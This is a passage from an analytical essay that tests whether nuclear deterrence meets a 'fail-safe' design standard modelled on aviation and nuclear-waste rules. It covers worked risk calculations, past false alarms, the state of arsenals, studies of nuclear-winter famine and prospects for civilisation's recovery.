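Nye and Rohlfing disagree about more than numbers. A workable "cannot" may contain a probability, as a defender of Nye might reply, but the standards use it differently. Under a probability limit, a government can keep a system whose failure would end civilisation, provided it makes failure rare enough. It cannot keep that system under a damage limit or a conditional limit, because the inspector starts by assuming that the system has failed.

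This difference would disappear if designers could use the credibility cut-off to excuse the worst failures. If they could dismiss a deliberate nuclear attack as too unlikely to count, the damage limit would in effect become a probability limit. The FAA does not allow this for aircraft. Engineers must assume that any single element, component or connection fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result is not catastrophic. Pilots must also be able, without exceptional skill or strength, to control the aircraft and bring it down on land or water after all its engines fail, however unlikely that is. This second requirement is the nearest precedent for Rohlfing's concern with the failure of a whole system.

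The FAA also applies both kinds of test together. Each catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A manufacturer cannot make up for failing one test by doing very well on the other. A government could treat the two nuclear standards the same way, requiring that failures be both survivable and rare.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a security system fails at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and half of its failures would exceed the damage threshold. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.25 per cent a year, which compounds to about 39 per cent over 200 years. If designers cut the share of failures that exceed the threshold to 1 per cent without changing how often the system fails, the chance over 200 years would be about 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that people restore the system after each survivable failure and run it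 as before.

Now suppose the analysts had underestimated the failure rate tenfold, so that it was really 5 per cent a year.

| Conditional severity | Chance of catastrophe in 200 years, failure rate 0.5% a year | Chance of catastrophe in 200 years, failure rate 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |

Catastrophe is almost certain at the high severity and unlikely at the low one, although a one in ten chance of losing civilisation is still a serious risk.

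Low severity protects against bad estimates less than a reader of the table might think. The tenfold error multiplies the yearly risk by ten in both rows, and it would do so whichever factor was small. A defender of the survival-chance standard could also reach the 1 per cent figure by leaving conditional severity at 50 per cent and cutting the failure rate to 0.01 per cent a year. If that rate then proved ten times too low, the chance of catastrophe would again be about 10 per cent.

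A limit on the damage a failure can cause is easier to check than a limit on how often failures happen. A failure rate of 0.01 per cent a year means an average of one failure in 10,000 years, and no one can observe a system long enough to confirm that. An inspector has a better chance of finding out how many warheads exist and how much damage they could do. This advantage is only partial, because the damage also depends on whether leaders stop after the first explosions.

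Low severity also gives people a chance to correct their mistakes. At the true rate of 5 per cent a year, the first failure would come after 20 years on average. With a conditional severity of 1 per cent, civilisation would almost certainly survive it, and the analysts would have reason to revise their estimate. The chance of surviving three failures would be 97 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if the conditional severity were 50 per cent. At the higher severity, people would probably not last long enough to learn much about the rate.

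A conditional limit is not enough on its own. A system that failed every year with a conditional severity of 1 per cent would have an 87 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 200 years. A government therefore also has to control the number of failures, either with a separate probability limit or by redesigning the system after each failure.

Officials could also improve the percentage by counting trivial failures. Suppose one kind of breakdown has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and always ends civilisation. If officials also count minor lapses that have a 9.9 per cent chance of happening each year, overall conditional severity falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, but the risk to civilisation stays the same. The FAA avoids this problem by assessing each failure condition separately, and a test for security systems should do the same.

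Severity and frequency may also be linked. Nye's usability paradox implies that leaders might be more willing to use weapons that do less damage. In the example, the cut in severity would reduce the risk of catastrophe unless failures became fifty times as frequent, with a probability of about 25 per cent a year. But a survivable nuclear failure could still kill millions of people, so a much smaller increase in frequency could outweigh the benefit.

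### The boundary of the system

A nuclear warhead is one-point safe if detonating its conventional explosive at any single point, as a crash might, has almost no chance of producing a nuclear explosion. This limit is conditional because it assumes an accidental detonation and restricts what may follow. Engineers could certify every warhead in an arsenal as one-point safe, and the arsenal could still destroy hundreds of cities if a leader gave the order. Whether the system counts as fail-safe or fail-deadly therefore depends on whether the inspector assesses each warhead alone or the whole arsenal, including the people who command it.

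The command system poses the same problem on a larger scale. *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network (Berghofer, 2025), describes nuclear fail-safe measures as safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. A 1958 memorandum by the US Air Force's chief of staff provides an early example, in which bombers could take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. A breakdown in communications would therefore stop the attack.

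The United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of such safeguards. The first, from 1990 to 1992, led the US Navy to add coded control devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles later in the decade. The reviewers had to assess both protection against unauthorised use and the ability to launch promptly and reliably when ordered. They would have counted a perfectly executed retaliatory strike as a success for the command system, although it is one of the worst failures under the design standard. Fail-safe reviews can make some routes to disaster less likely, but a state could adopt every recommendation without reducing the damage its arsenal could do.

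Even a whole national arsenal is too narrow a boundary for the test, because the damage depends on how other states respond. A country with twenty warheads might pass if its arsenal were assessed alone, but fail once the inspector considered the larger arsenals that using those warheads could bring into the war. If the test assessed all nine arsenals only as a group, however, every government could say that the danger came from the other eight. Aircraft manufacturers face a similar problem with connected systems, and the eCFR rule requires them to evaluate each one "separately and in relation to other systems". Applied to nuclear forces, this approach would make each government answer for its own arsenal and for the reactions it could set off.

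The inspector also has to decide which harm to attribute to the system. A sprinkler can fail by flooding a building or by staying dry while the building burns. Its designer can limit the flood by limiting the water supply, but cannot limit the fire in the same way. Security systems can also fail in both ways. An inspector should record the harm a system could cause separately from the harm it might fail to prevent, because the two need different remedies.

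### The failures that count

The section of the aviation regulations on system failures requires only that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. In guidance that has no legal force, the FAA interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour for each failure condition. The agency treats a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It does not expect such a failure to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type.

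A nuclear force that is always on alert runs about 8,766 hours a year. If its chance of failure were one in a billion per hour, it would fail about once in 114,000 years. Rohlfing's estimate of half a per cent a year for a global nuclear catastrophe is about 570 times as high. The comparison is rough, since the FAA applies its figure to each failure condition and the total for a whole aircraft can be higher. But the failures it covers are also far smaller than a nuclear war.

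For the design standard, the ban on catastrophic single failures is more useful than the figure. Where one leader can order a launch, that leader's judgement is a single point of failure. So is a warning system whose false alarm could by itself persuade the leader to launch. The inspector would assume that the bad decision or false alarm had happened and examine the consequences. The ban has exceptions even in aviation. For example, the main rule does not cover an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing, which the FAA deals with under other sections.

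The 2024 amendments also tightened the rules on latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The summed probability of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure may not exceed one in 1,000. Once a hidden failure exists, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be "remote", which the guidance puts at about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. A nuclear command network could likewise contain an undiscovered software flaw that has no effect until a crisis. The US Congress cited new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare when it ordered a second fail-safe review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022.

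The comparison with aircraft fails when there is an opponent. Backup systems work because two parts rarely fail by chance in the same hour, but an attacker can look for one method that disables both. A crisis can also produce a false alarm, a frightened leader and a break in communications on the same day. Rohlfing argues that a just security system should not assume conflict has disappeared, so the test has to include intelligent opponents and failures with a common cause.

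Regulators have dealt with unpredictable human behaviour before. The National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for predicting what people will do thousands of years from now, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. The repository rule avoids the need for such a prediction by requiring the US Department of Energy to assume that people drilling for water will one day bore through a decayed waste package. The department must then show that the resulting radiation dose stays within the legal limit.

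A security standard could likewise assume that a leader decides to use nuclear weapons, so the inspector would not need to estimate how likely that decision was. But the waste rule describes one accidental borehole, made with present-day methods, and a nuclear attacker would have many more options. The standard would therefore need to assume large attacks as well as the most convenient small one.

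### The damage threshold

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation or set it back on a global scale. The Act defines existential risk separately, and limits it to human extinction. The first definition is close to Rohlfing's phrase about fundamental disruption and has the same gap, because it does not specify how much harm is significant. Congress wanted officials to assess such risks and plan for them, which they can do without an exact boundary, but an inspector needs one to decide whether a system passes or fails.

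The easiest measure to state is the number of deaths, with a threshold such as 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. But deaths can be a poor measure of damage to civilisation. Societies might lose a tenth of their people and keep their institutions, or lose electricity and trade for decades with fewer deaths.

The loss of food supply is a useful second measure because an inspector could estimate it without predicting how governments would share what is left. Two wars that caused the same crop losses could have very different death tolls if exporting countries kept trading after one and stopped after the other.

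Recovery time is closest to Rohlfing's wording. Her essay lists power, water, food, health care, finance and international trade among the services that a nuclear war could take away. The inspector could estimate how long most people would wait for these to return to their earlier level. Because this measures the time from when the services fail to when they return, it also makes clear that the standard concerns disrupting civilisation *for* ten years, not setting it back *by* ten years. However, the evidence is thin. Rohlfing notes that no comprehensive research exists on what would happen if several of these systems failed together.

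"Years", "decades" and "centuries" lead to very different standards. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system fails at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and that after a failure there is a 30 per cent chance that recovery takes more than three years, a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 30, and a 1 per cent chance that it takes more than 300.

| Recovery threshold | Conditional severity | Chance of exceeding the threshold at least once in 200 years |
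|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 26% |
| 30 years | 10% | 10% |
| 300 years | 1% | 1% |

With a conditional limit of 1 per cent, this system would pass only at the threshold of 300 years. At three years it would exceed the limit thirtyfold. Two inspectors who agreed on every fact about the system could therefore give opposite verdicts if they used different thresholds.

Rohlfing's sentence forbids all three lengths of disruption. A regulator could instead grade them, as the FAA grades failures as major, hazardous or catastrophic and lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold at each step. If a single threshold is needed, ten years is a reasonable compromise, because many wars and epidemics might count as the end of normal civilisation at three years, and at a hundred a system could pass even if its failure would leave several generations living in ruins.

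All these measures are global totals, which can hide terrible losses. A failure that killed everyone in a country of 50 million people would kill less than one per cent of humanity. The Yucca Mountain rule instead protects a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater and drinks two litres of it every day. A standard for the survival of civilisation cannot protect each individual in this way without becoming a ban on any serious harm to anyone. A system could therefore pass and still be unjust, and Rohlfing's objections to killing innocent people would still apply to it.

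### The time horizon

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose from the Yucca Mountain repository to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. A federal appeals court ruled against that period in July 2004. According to the EPA, the court found it inconsistent with the National Academy of Sciences' recommendation to limit exposure at the time of peak risk. In 2008 the EPA responded by adding a limit of 100 millirem a year from 10,000 years to one million years after disposal. Both limits were still in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

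A rule that covers a million years has to make some large simplifications. The Department of Energy must vary its assumptions about geology, water and climate, but it must assume that society, technology and human biology will stay as they are at the time of its licence application. The rule also excludes events with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in any year. This exclusion matters more over such a long period, because an event at that cut-off has about a 1 per cent chance of happening within a million years.

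An analysis of a nuclear security system that held society and technology constant would leave out most of the danger, because alliances, leaders and weapons can change within a decade, much faster than rock. A certificate for the next thousand years would therefore be worth very little, however careful the analysis. A better model is an expiring licence that requires the operator to meet the conditional limit in every year of the system's life and to prove compliance again at fixed intervals, after every failure, and whenever a technology or an opponent changes the assumptions.

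A long horizon is still useful for comparing systems, because small yearly risks add up. The Academy's advice about peak risk also applies. A security system may be most dangerous while changing from one arrangement to another, so an inspector should examine that period as well as the finished design.

### The evidence and the judge

The EPA wrote the Yucca Mountain standard, the Department of Energy has to demonstrate compliance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether it has. The Commission looks for a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply. The rule expressly requires less than absolute proof, because absolute proof about the distant future is impossible. It is sensible to read Rohlfing's "cannot" the same way, provided the operator has to produce the evidence and does not get the benefit of the doubt.

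The Commission judges the repository by the arithmetic mean of the projected doses. Averaging damage would be a mistake for the design standard, because many harmless outcomes could mask a small chance of losing civilisation. But averaging uncertain estimates of conditional severity does make sense. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that conditional severity is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. The average is about 3 per cent, so the system fails a 1 per cent limit even though its true conditional severity is probably below that.

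A calculated probability should not be enough on its own to show that a security system meets the requirement. The FAA advises that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain. Manufacturers have to justify their assumptions, data and methods, and the agency also relies on engineering judgement. Nuclear analysts have much less data, so they should rely more on physical features that limit damage than on estimates of how leaders will behave.

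The hardest question is who would judge whether a system meets the requirement. Congress ordered both American fail-safe reviews, and the reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the organisations that run the nuclear forces. Even so, Congress received the findings of the first review only in a classified briefing. Berghofer reports that by October 2025 the Trump administration had made no public statement about the second, which the reviewers had completed shortly before it took office. Other countries would also be harmed by a failure, but they cannot check the reviews' findings.

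Most governments could disclose more than they do. France's defence code sets out how the country separates the people who control the security of its nuclear weapons from those who would carry out a launch, and the government reports to parliament on these arrangements. But no state is likely to let foreign inspectors test its launch procedures for weaknesses, since an enemy could use the findings.

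One practical reason to limit damage is that foreign inspectors can count missiles and warheads without learning how to interfere with a launch. Rohlfing points to New START, the treaty that allowed the United States and Russia to verify limits on each other's deployed strategic warheads. An estimate of the worst damage could therefore start from facts that other governments had checked, whereas an estimate of the failure rate would depend mainly on secrets.

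### A draft specification

The draft below uses a conditional limit because it can account for uncertainty about escalation and recovery. A damage limit would have to ignore these effects or treat them as certain. Where physics caps the damage, the operator can use the cap as evidence that the system meets the conditional limit. A government or a treaty conference could choose different numbers. With a limit of 1 per cent per failure, a system could fail five times before the accumulated chance of catastrophe reached about 5 per cent, the total risk that Nye was prepared to accept.

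A system passes if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it meets the limit for every class of failure. It fails if the evidence shows that it exceeds the limit for at least one. Otherwise the verdict is "unproven", and the operator may not present the system as meeting the standard.

| Item | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Weapons, command systems, institutions and people, assessed by themselves and together with the reactions they could set off in other states |
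| Failures to assume, however unlikely | Deliberate use, including large-scale use; launch on false information; accident or theft; cyberattack; secret violation of an agreement; collapse of the whole system |
| Other failures | Included unless their chance is below one in 100 million a year |
| Harm to record | Harm the system causes and harm it fails to prevent, listed separately |
| Damage threshold | Any one of these: more than 10% of humanity dead within five years; world food supply down by more than a fifth for at least two years; essential services still not restored for most people after ten years |
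| Limit | Conditional severity of no more than 1% for each class of failure; a low failure rate cannot compensate for a higher figure |
| Sensitivity check | The same test with recovery thresholds of three years and 100 years |
| Time horizon | The system's whole life, including the transition to it, with a new assessment every ten years and after any failure or major change; accumulated risk reported over 200 years |
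| Evidence | The operator must prove compliance, using average estimates of conditional severity and stating their range |
| Judge | A body independent of the operator, with access to the evidence and a duty to publish its verdict |

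## Does nuclear deterrence meet the standard?

Under the draft specification, the inspector needs to know that nuclear deterrence can fail and in what ways, because the limit applies separately to each class of failure. The specification does not require anyone to show that deterrence will probably fail.

### How deterrence can fail

In her essay, Rohlfing argues that deterrence addresses only a deliberate attack, but that it could also fail through accidents, miscalculation, irrational leaders, cyberattacks or a terrorist explosion that starts a larger exchange. She argues that preparing for a deliberate attack makes these other dangers worse, because keeping missiles ready to fire and regularly practising launches create more opportunities for a mistake. She calls accidents, misperceptions and false warnings "equally likely pathways to nuclear use". She gives no evidence that they are equally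 likely, but the design standard requires only that they be possible.

False warnings are dangerous because leaders have little time to decide how to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and warning staff need part of that time to detect and assess it. A president who wanted to launch American land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them would have a few minutes to decide. American warning computers displayed false attacks twice within seven months.

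On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of alarm, and alerted missile crews. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without the president. Meanwhile, the officers checked the data directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and concluded after about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The Air Force later built a separate site for tests.

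A safeguard caused the second alarm. On 3 June 1980, the displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific commander's flying command post took off, before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The warning centre constantly sent test messages to check its communication lines, using the format of a real attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Engineers later changed the test messages so they no longer resembled warnings.

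### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The 1980 alarm closely fits a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that some systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to have much chance to intervene. He expected small faults in systems with both properties to combine sooner or later into a serious accident, however careful the staff were. More safety devices might not help, because each one adds parts and connections.

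Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run hazardous operations every day with very few disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and junior staff who had the authority to stop a dangerous operation. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

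Sagan, who later replied to Nye in the 2023 symposium, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the more optimistic high-reliability theory, since no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found a long series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Tampa, Florida. They had been running a tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan also found that the military learned less from these events than high-reliability theory predicts, partly because units had reasons to hide their mistakes.

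The Berkeley researchers replied that they had described how some organisations achieve reliability and had never promised that it would last. The record since 1945 fits both theories, because either good practice or luck could explain it. However, carrier crews learn from thousands of landings and can stop flying in bad conditions. Nuclear commanders have almost no experience of real crises, and they raise the alert level just when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Assuming that nuclear forces can match the carriers' reliability is therefore risky.

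Perrow compared the damage each accident-prone system could do with its benefits and with the cost of alternatives. He recommended keeping and improving airliners and chemical plants while giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His advice resembles Rohlfing's design standard because it gives so much weight to the worst possible damage, but the standard does not let benefits offset that damage. Because Perrow did weigh benefits, someone who believes that deterrence has prevented another world war could accept his theory of accidents and reject his advice.

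### Leaders, intruders and terrorists

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended harmlessly because people checked the evidence and behaved sensibly. Sharon Weiner, another participant in the symposium, doubts that deterrence can count on this. According to the symposium's introduction, *The Continuing Relevance of Nuclear Ethics*, she thinks deterrence theory assumes too much rationality and intention and too little luck. Weiner (2023) adds that American policy has adopted rules on proportionality and the protection of civilians, but that no president has limited nuclear weapons to self-defence. A president could therefore still order a first strike deliberately, as well as by mistake.

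Cyberattacks could make such a decision harder. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, rivals would want to break into each other's nuclear command systems to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable weapons in war. An intruder would find it extremely difficult to gain covert remote control of such a system, but could do harm without it. A government that discovers an intrusion during a crisis may not know whether its forces still work, or whether the intruder is preparing to attack. Terrorists could cause similar confusion by breaking in or by setting off a weapon that officials wrongly blame on another state.

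None of this shows how often deterrence will fail, but it does show that the failures in the specification are credible.

### The arsenals in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025. Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, including retired warheads not yet dismantled. China had about 600, and the other six had about 1,000 in total. About 3,900 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, including about 2,100 on high alert. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the 1980s peak at more than 70,000. The decline since then may be over. In the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon describes stockpiles as increasing.

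New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an extension, as the Ukrainian outlet Focus reported in *Вогняні бурі, чорний дощ і голод* (2026). After that, neither country was bound by treaty to respect the old limits or to let the other check its numbers.

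The loss of the treaty weakens the evidence an inspector could use, but even the treaty let the two countries deploy 3,100 strategic warheads between them, far too many to keep the damage survivable. They also plan to keep such forces for a long time. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the next American land-based missile, Sentinel, is supposed to remain in service until about 2075, and that practically every nuclear-armed state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal.

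### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill far more people through hunger than through explosions. Rohlfing cites a study that the climate scientist Lili Xia and nine colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. Xia's team started with six amounts of soot that burning cities might send into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Soot can stay there for years because rain does not wash it out. The team used a climate model to calculate the loss of sunlight, warmth and rain, and other models to estimate the effects on maize, wheat, rice, soybeans, grass and sea fish. They then calculated how many people each country could feed.

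The five smaller scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The largest involves attacks on cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The last column compares the famine figure with the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010.

| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons on cities | Yield of each, kilotons | Direct deaths, millions | People without food after two years, millions | Share of population without food |
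|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

The famine figures depend heavily on how people respond. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stopped and that countries had already used up their stored food. Each country gave half of its livestock grain to people instead, and shared its food so that as many as possible got the 1,911 kilocalories a day they needed to survive. Real governments might distribute food less well within their borders, but they might also continue some trade. Under these assumptions, a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. In the team's most optimistic case, there was enough food for everyone even with that much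 soot, because people ate all the crops normally fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

Cooperation could not prevent a famine after the largest war, because crop production would fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. Even after the war that produced the least soot, crop production would fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. The climate effects would last about a decade and be worst in the first few years.

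The largest scenario may be too large for present arsenals. It uses more weapons on cities than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2025, so the attackers would have to bring warheads out of storage. But with 500 weapons, about a ninth as many, the estimated number of people without food is still almost half as large.

### The dispute over soot

Xia's team started from an assumed amount of soot, and the most serious scientific dispute is over whether a war would produce that much. The amount depends on how much fuel a city contains per square kilometre, how large an area burns, what share of the fuel turns into soot and how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere. Errors in these four estimates multiply, so if each were half as large as the team assumed, 150 million tonnes would shrink to about nine million.

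In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated in detail the fire from one 15-kiloton explosion. They applied the results to a war with 100 such explosions. In their simulations, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so they concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Toon, fellow atmospheric scientist Alan Robock and their colleague Charles Bardeen objected that the simulated area resembled the suburbs of Atlanta and contained much less fuel than the centre of a South Asian city. The Los Alamos group answered that more fuel did not change its conclusion.

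A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main American weapons design laboratory, suggests why the groups disagree. The simulated war had little effect on the climate when the researchers assumed that cities contained little fuel, but when they assumed dense fuel, the smoke rose high enough to cool the world for several years. The density of fuel in real cities is therefore one of the main unknowns, and scientists could measure it.

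Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 support Robock and Toon's account of how soot rises. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, and it stayed there for months. But these fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the smallest amount in Xia's study, and they do not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

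Ross observes that since the 1980s, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories have a stake in the answer, because an attacker whose own population would starve gains nothing from a successful first strike. That is a good reason to want independent checks, but it does not show which estimate is right, and the Livermore study does not fit this simple division. Many university researchers want disarmament, so they have a stake too.

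In 2021 Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review committee examined classified models of the fires and then the published research. It ran no models of its own and estimated no deaths, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four war scenarios for future research, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. Even the largest scenario has less than half as many warheads as Xia's largest war, and some of its warheads would hit military targets outside cities.

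The National Academies committee found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about urban fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. Scientists cannot reliably predict whether an explosion's blast would put out fires or spread them, or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rose. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from explosion to famine, and the committee concluded that nobody can yet calculate the precise consequences of a particular war. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. Toon complained in his CISAC abstract that no federal agency had developed a research programme.

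The United Nations is also preparing an assessment, its first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly established a panel, which now has 21 scientists, to study the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. Its subjects include climate, radiation, public health and the world economy. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). One member is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, one of the laboratories in the dispute, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that the panel consulted governments and other experts in New York in April 2026. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the panel's work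 as in progress.

### Losing power, trade and government together

In their famine models, Xia's team calculated the effects of soot far from the fighting but left out damaged power stations, radioactive contamination and broken supply chains in the countries at war. Modern farms need fuel, fertiliser, machinery and a way to move the harvest. If those failed at the same time as the weather, a country might grow less food than the models predict and lose more of it before anyone could eat it.

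One of Rohlfing's examples, the winter storm that hit Texas in 2021, shows how such failures reinforce each other. Cold weather stopped some gas wells and power stations. Grid operators cut electricity to parts of the state to save the rest of the network, but some of the cuts hit equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which then produced less electricity. Water systems lost pressure because pumps and treatment works had no power. Texas recovered quickly because the storm passed and the rest of the country still worked.

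A nuclear war could remove that outside help. Engineers need communications and transport to repair a power grid, and both need electricity. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take more than a year even in peacetime. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could damage electrical equipment over a wide area, even if no city were destroyed. Governments would have to ration fuel and food after losing some of their own officials and communications.

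In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, October 2026), Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, explains why even a limited exchange could have such distant effects. Food, energy, trade and financial systems have little spare capacity because their designers aimed for efficiency. This mechanism is plausible, but researchers have no comparable event from which to estimate how far the failures would spread. People also improvise when systems fail, and the connections that spread a shock can bring relief from unaffected places.

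Studies of emergency food have the same gap. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers diets that could keep people healthy after a war that sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, but treats the condition of industry, energy and trade as a major uncertainty. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for combinations of hardy crops, such as wheat and carrots, that could feed New Zealand from the least land if it had no foreign trade. Farmers would still need diesel, and New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022.

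The missing effects could raise or lower the death toll. Continued trade and new foods could save many people whom Xia's team counted as starving, while power failures and failures of government could kill many who the team expected would have enough food. Nobody has combined these effects in one tested model, so the published death tolls are neither upper nor lower limits.

### Would civilisation recover?

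Evidence on how long a disruption would last is weaker than evidence on deaths. The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points to Hiroshima, where trams were running again within three days and the population returned to its earlier level in little more than a decade. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death in the fourteenth century, yet its states, farms and universities survived.

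These cases are encouraging evidence of what survivors can do, but each differs from a global nuclear war in an important way. Hiroshima was one city in a country with working farms and railways, and it later received outside help. The Black Death left buildings and tools intact, and most medieval Europeans grew food without distant suppliers. Rome is less encouraging. Its population fell from perhaps a million at the height of the empire to a few tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and did not reach a million again until the 1930s. This shows that a complex society can lose its former scale for many centuries, although the decline of one city is not the collapse of world civilisation.

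Survivors of a modern war would have a great advantage over medieval Romans because they would know that electricity, vaccines and high-yield crops were possible, and would have books, machines and scrap metal to work with. Parts of the southern hemisphere might keep functioning governments. In the largest war Xia models, Australia still has enough food, mainly because its wheat crop holds up well, although an influx of refugees could change that.

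The main argument against a quick recovery is that modern technology needs many specialists and suppliers at once. A country might still know how to make computer chips but lack the pure chemicals, precision tools and customers that a chip factory needs. People have also used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, which could slow a second industrial revolution. MacAskill takes the loss of accessible coal seriously, though survivors could use remaining deposits, hydropower and charcoal. War between surviving groups or another disaster could delay recovery further.

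About a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the modelled countries would survive Xia's largest war scenario. If their numbers then grew by 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest rate the world has ever recorded, they would need about 96 years to return to 6.7 billion. At 1 per cent a year, they would need about 191. These rough figures suggest that a world with as many people, specialists and markets as before would take generations to return, though a smaller society could restore power, medicine and trade much sooner.

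### Extinction, centuries and decades

Nuclear deterrence probably meets a standard that forbids only human extinction. Even the most severe estimate of famine after a nuclear war leaves survivors in many countries, and most of the soot would be gone after about a decade. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to wipe out humanity directly. They add that it would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats, so it could contribute to extinction without causing it alone.

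The draft limit of 1 per cent per failure is demanding even here. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next century. If the chance of a war large enough to pose that risk were 5 per cent, his estimate would imply that 2 per cent of such wars lead to existential catastrophe, and if the chance were 50 per cent, 0.2 per cent. His figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the share of such wars that lead to extinction should be lower. Nuclear deterrence therefore probably meets the limit for extinction, though nobody can demonstrate this with much precision.

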